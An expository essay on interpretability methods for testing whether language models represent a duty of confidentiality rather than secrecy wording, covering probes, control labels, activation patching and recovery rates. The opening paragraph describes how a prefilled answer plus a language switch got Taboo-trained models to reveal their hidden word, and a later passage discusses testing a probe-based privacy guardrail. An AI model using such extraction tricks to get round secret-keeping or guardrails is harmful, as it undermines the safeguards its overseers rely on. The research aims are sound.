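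Whether a model keeps a secret can depend on the language it is asked to use. Cywiński and colleagues found that their Taboo models still refused when asked for the hidden word in another language. But when the researchers also supplied the beginning of the answer, asking for another language made the models far more likely to reveal the word. The researchers suspect that training had suppressed the English tokens and left the concept untouched. If so, the apparent secret-keeping was partly a habit of avoiding the English word.

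Unlike the others, the rule about rain tests whether a model can apply a norm that the prompt supplies. A model may have learned from its training texts that consulting specialists are proper recipients and dinner guests aren't, but it can't have learned a rule about bakers and rainfall. A direction that worked for the doctor cases in any wording but failed in Oru would still represent something about human customs, though it wouldn't be a general representation of who may tell what to whom.

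### Familiar words with new meanings

A prompt can also change what a word means. In the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word such as "red", and the word's familiar meaning interferes. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026, not the Wang who led the research on contextual integrity) gives language models a similar test. One prompt defines "doctor" as "forest" and asks for a word related to "doctor". The right answer is "forest", but the usual meaning of "doctor" suggests "hospital". The control prompt replaces "doctor" with a neutral word such as "class" and keeps the same two possible answers.

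The measure is how strongly the model prefers the right answer,

*S* = log *P*(forest) − log *P*(hospital)

and the interference is the average *S* for several bland words minus the *S* for "doctor". On a small Gemma model, *S* was 16.64 with the bland words and 8.03 with "doctor". Even in the second case, the model considered "forest" about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital". It followed the definition, but the old meaning had cut its preference from a ratio of about 17 million.

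Average interference was positive in all 11 models, across 176 words and four styles of prompt. It was largest for arbitrary new meanings, at 3.97 on the same scale, which reduces the ratio by a factor of about 53. For words redefined as their opposites, it was 1.16, a factor of about 3. Interference was greater for words with stronger usual associations, except when they were redefined as their opposites. The prompts were short and in English. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better.

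A secrecy version of the test could define office labels so that, in one firm, "confidential" means "printed on blue paper" and "amber" means "for the finance team only". When a salesman asks for a report, the one marked "confidential" should score high if the direction tracks secrecy wording, and the one marked "amber" should score high if it tracks the duty to withhold the report from him. A third label, "violet", could also mean "printed on blue paper" and serve as a control that involves neither secrecy wording nor a duty.

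The results for "doctor" suggest that even a model that follows the definitions well would score the confidential report somewhat above the violet one, so requiring a wording effect of zero would be too strict. A more reasonable test is whether the amber report scores clearly above the confidential one, and whether it still does with other labels.

### Word-count baselines and control labels

Some checks test the prompts and the probe rather than the model. On a well-built crossed set, a word-count classifier should have an AUROC of about 0.5 for duty, and exactly 0.5 on the role swap. If it scores higher, the prompts still contain a cue, such as the future tense in the café sentences. Every experiment should include this check. In Noël's study, the two groups of prompts differed so much on the surface that a direction built to contain no information about evaluation still reproduced a substantial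 part of each published score.

Another worry is that the probe has simply memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this with random labels. Their real task was to recognise parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can only learn such labels by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two accuracies selectivity:

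| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network is slightly more accurate on the real task, but its accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could have learned almost any labels.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control that would suit tests of privacy well. Its probes predict whether copying an activation from a model's written reasoning helps the model to answer directly. Success depends partly on where in the reasoning the activation comes from, so the researchers shuffled the labels among activations from the same position. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn which positions tend to succeed. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, by an average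 of 0.28 in AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another.

A researcher could shuffle the labels among prompts that share a recipient. Suppose that disclosure is proper in 90 of 100 prompts about a specialist and in 10 of 100 about a journalist. A probe that has learned only the recipients has an AUROC of 0.90 with either real or shuffled labels, so its selectivity is zero. A probe that also uses the terms of the disclosure can approach 1.0 on the real labels but not on the shuffled ones.

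*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions the original method because its random label for a word never changes, whereas "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences. The control therefore rewards pure memorising and hardly resembles language. The method has a more serious limitation for secrecy. A probe that responds only to the word "secret" would do very well on ordinary pairs and no better than chance on random labels, so its selectivity would be excellent. Control labels can show that a probe has found something real in the activations, but only crossed prompts can show that it has found the duty of confidentiality rather than the word "secret".

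### Patching the answer

To find out whether the model uses a direction, a researcher can change it in the middle of a role-swap prompt. Bob asks Nora for the news in two runs, one in which she may tell him and one in which she may not. At a chosen layer and token, the researcher gives the forbidden run the permitted run's value along the direction **v** and changes nothing else:

**h**′ = **h**_forbidden + ((**h**_permitted − **h**_forbidden) · **v**)**v**

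Here **v** has length 1. The effect is measurable as a recovery rate, which the Stroop-style study also uses. If *M* is the model's preference for telling over not telling, then

*R* = (*M*_patched − *M*_forbidden) / (*M*_permitted − *M*_forbidden)

If *M* is −4 in the forbidden run, 2 in the permitted run and 1.4 after patching, *R* is 5.4/6, or 0.9. *R* should be near 0 for a direction that represents secrecy wording, because both prompts contain the same words, and near 1 for a direction that represents the duty of confidentiality and that the model relies on.

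General refusal could also produce a high *R*, since the model is about to decline in one run and answer in the other. To help check for this, the researcher can use a scenario in which Nora may not tell Bob and Bob is in the room, then ask "Can Nora speak freely now?" in one prompt and "Should Nora wait until Bob has left?" in another. The right answers are "no" and "yes". Removing the duty not to tell Bob should reverse both, whereas a push towards agreeing or refusing would move both answers in the same direction.

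Such an experiment also needs a control that patches in activations from a different item, as in Wang's Stroop-style study. In five models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, Wang copied activations from the control prompt into prompts that redefined a word as its opposite. Patching the defined word, its new meaning and the later question together gave an average *R* between 0.92 and 1.06. When the activation for the new meaning came from a different item, recovery fell in all 142 cases, and average *R* dropped below zero in every model.

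In the Stroop-style study, both matching and mismatched patches made the tempting old answer less likely, but only the matching patch largely preserved the right one. Measuring only the old answer would have made both look successful, much as a fall in disclosure can make a broken model look discreet. A study of secrecy should therefore also report whether permitted people still get their answer. The prompts that supply its patched activations should differ only in the duty of confidentiality. In the Stroop-style study, the mismatched activations usually came from a different word, which Wang acknowledges confounds the word's identity with its context.

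A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret. Harding argues that a fair test of use must reduce the information available to every plausible way of decoding it, because we don't know how later layers decode it. A model may also represent the same fact along several directions, in which case changing one would do little. An *R* near 0 therefore counts as evidence against the model using this direction, but the model may still use a representation of the duty elsewhere.

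### Is meaning only richer word statistics?

A sceptic might reply that these tests can never show that a model represents meaning, because everything in a language model comes from patterns in text and every activation is a function of the tokens in the prompt. On this view, a direction that passed all the tests would be a more elaborate statistic about words.

Under the definition used here, whether a state is a semantic representation depends on which differences between prompts change it, not on where it came from. The state does depend on the words, but a person reading about Tom and Ana also has only the words to go on. Word counts are similar for Nora's two rules and different for the Secret Garden and the Corner café. A state that follows the duty shows the opposite pattern. The two kinds of state predict different behaviour, which the experiments measure.

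Researchers can also test directly whether a model keeps a record of the situation. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes probes for whether statements about things in a story are true, such as "the chest contains a key" or "somebody has eaten the apple." The correct label changes when events in the story make a statement true or false. "Ana knows about the ring" would be a statement of the same kind.

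A more specific version of the objection is that the model has stored the answers. Yetman argues that, at least in some important cases, language models are not look-up tables with some randomness. The role-swap test makes a literal table implausible. With 100 names, there are 9,900 ways to choose one permitted and one forbidden person, and either might ask, which makes 19,800 cases before any change to the news or the phrasing. A simple rule, such as looking for the name after "may tell", could still cover them all. The unstated rule about proposals matters because there is no such phrase to find.

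The sceptic is right that passing these tests would prove less than the word "meaning" may suggest. Yetman leaves open whether language models represent the world or only features of text, and whether they understand anything. Harding sets aside how a model's states could refer to real things, arguing that researchers need to know what those states represent either way. A direction that passed would show that the model tracks who may know what in the situation described, but not that it cares about confidentiality or has any idea what a betrayal is like.

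### Nobody seems to have run these tests on secrecy

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have measured a model's activations while varying secrecy wording independently of a duty of confidentiality, or while swapping roles. *NeuroFilter* (2026) has similar aims. It uses probes as a guardrail to detect attempts to obtain information improperly, and it criticises earlier safety probes for treating harm as a single concept when privacy depends on relationships. A role swap would be a natural test of that guardrail. Thornton and colleagues note that small variations can change models' judgments of privacy norms, which is a reason to expect some sensitivity to wording.

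The contextual-integrity study would be the easiest place to start, because its code and data are public. In the pair about Alex's diagnosis, the recipient, setting and purpose change together. In one extra sentence, the doctor could consult the specialist about the treatment at the dinner party, out of the other guests' hearing. In another, the doctor could gossip about the diagnosis in a clinic consulting room with a specialist who has no part in the patient's care. A probe that had learned to associate parties with impropriety would get both wrong.
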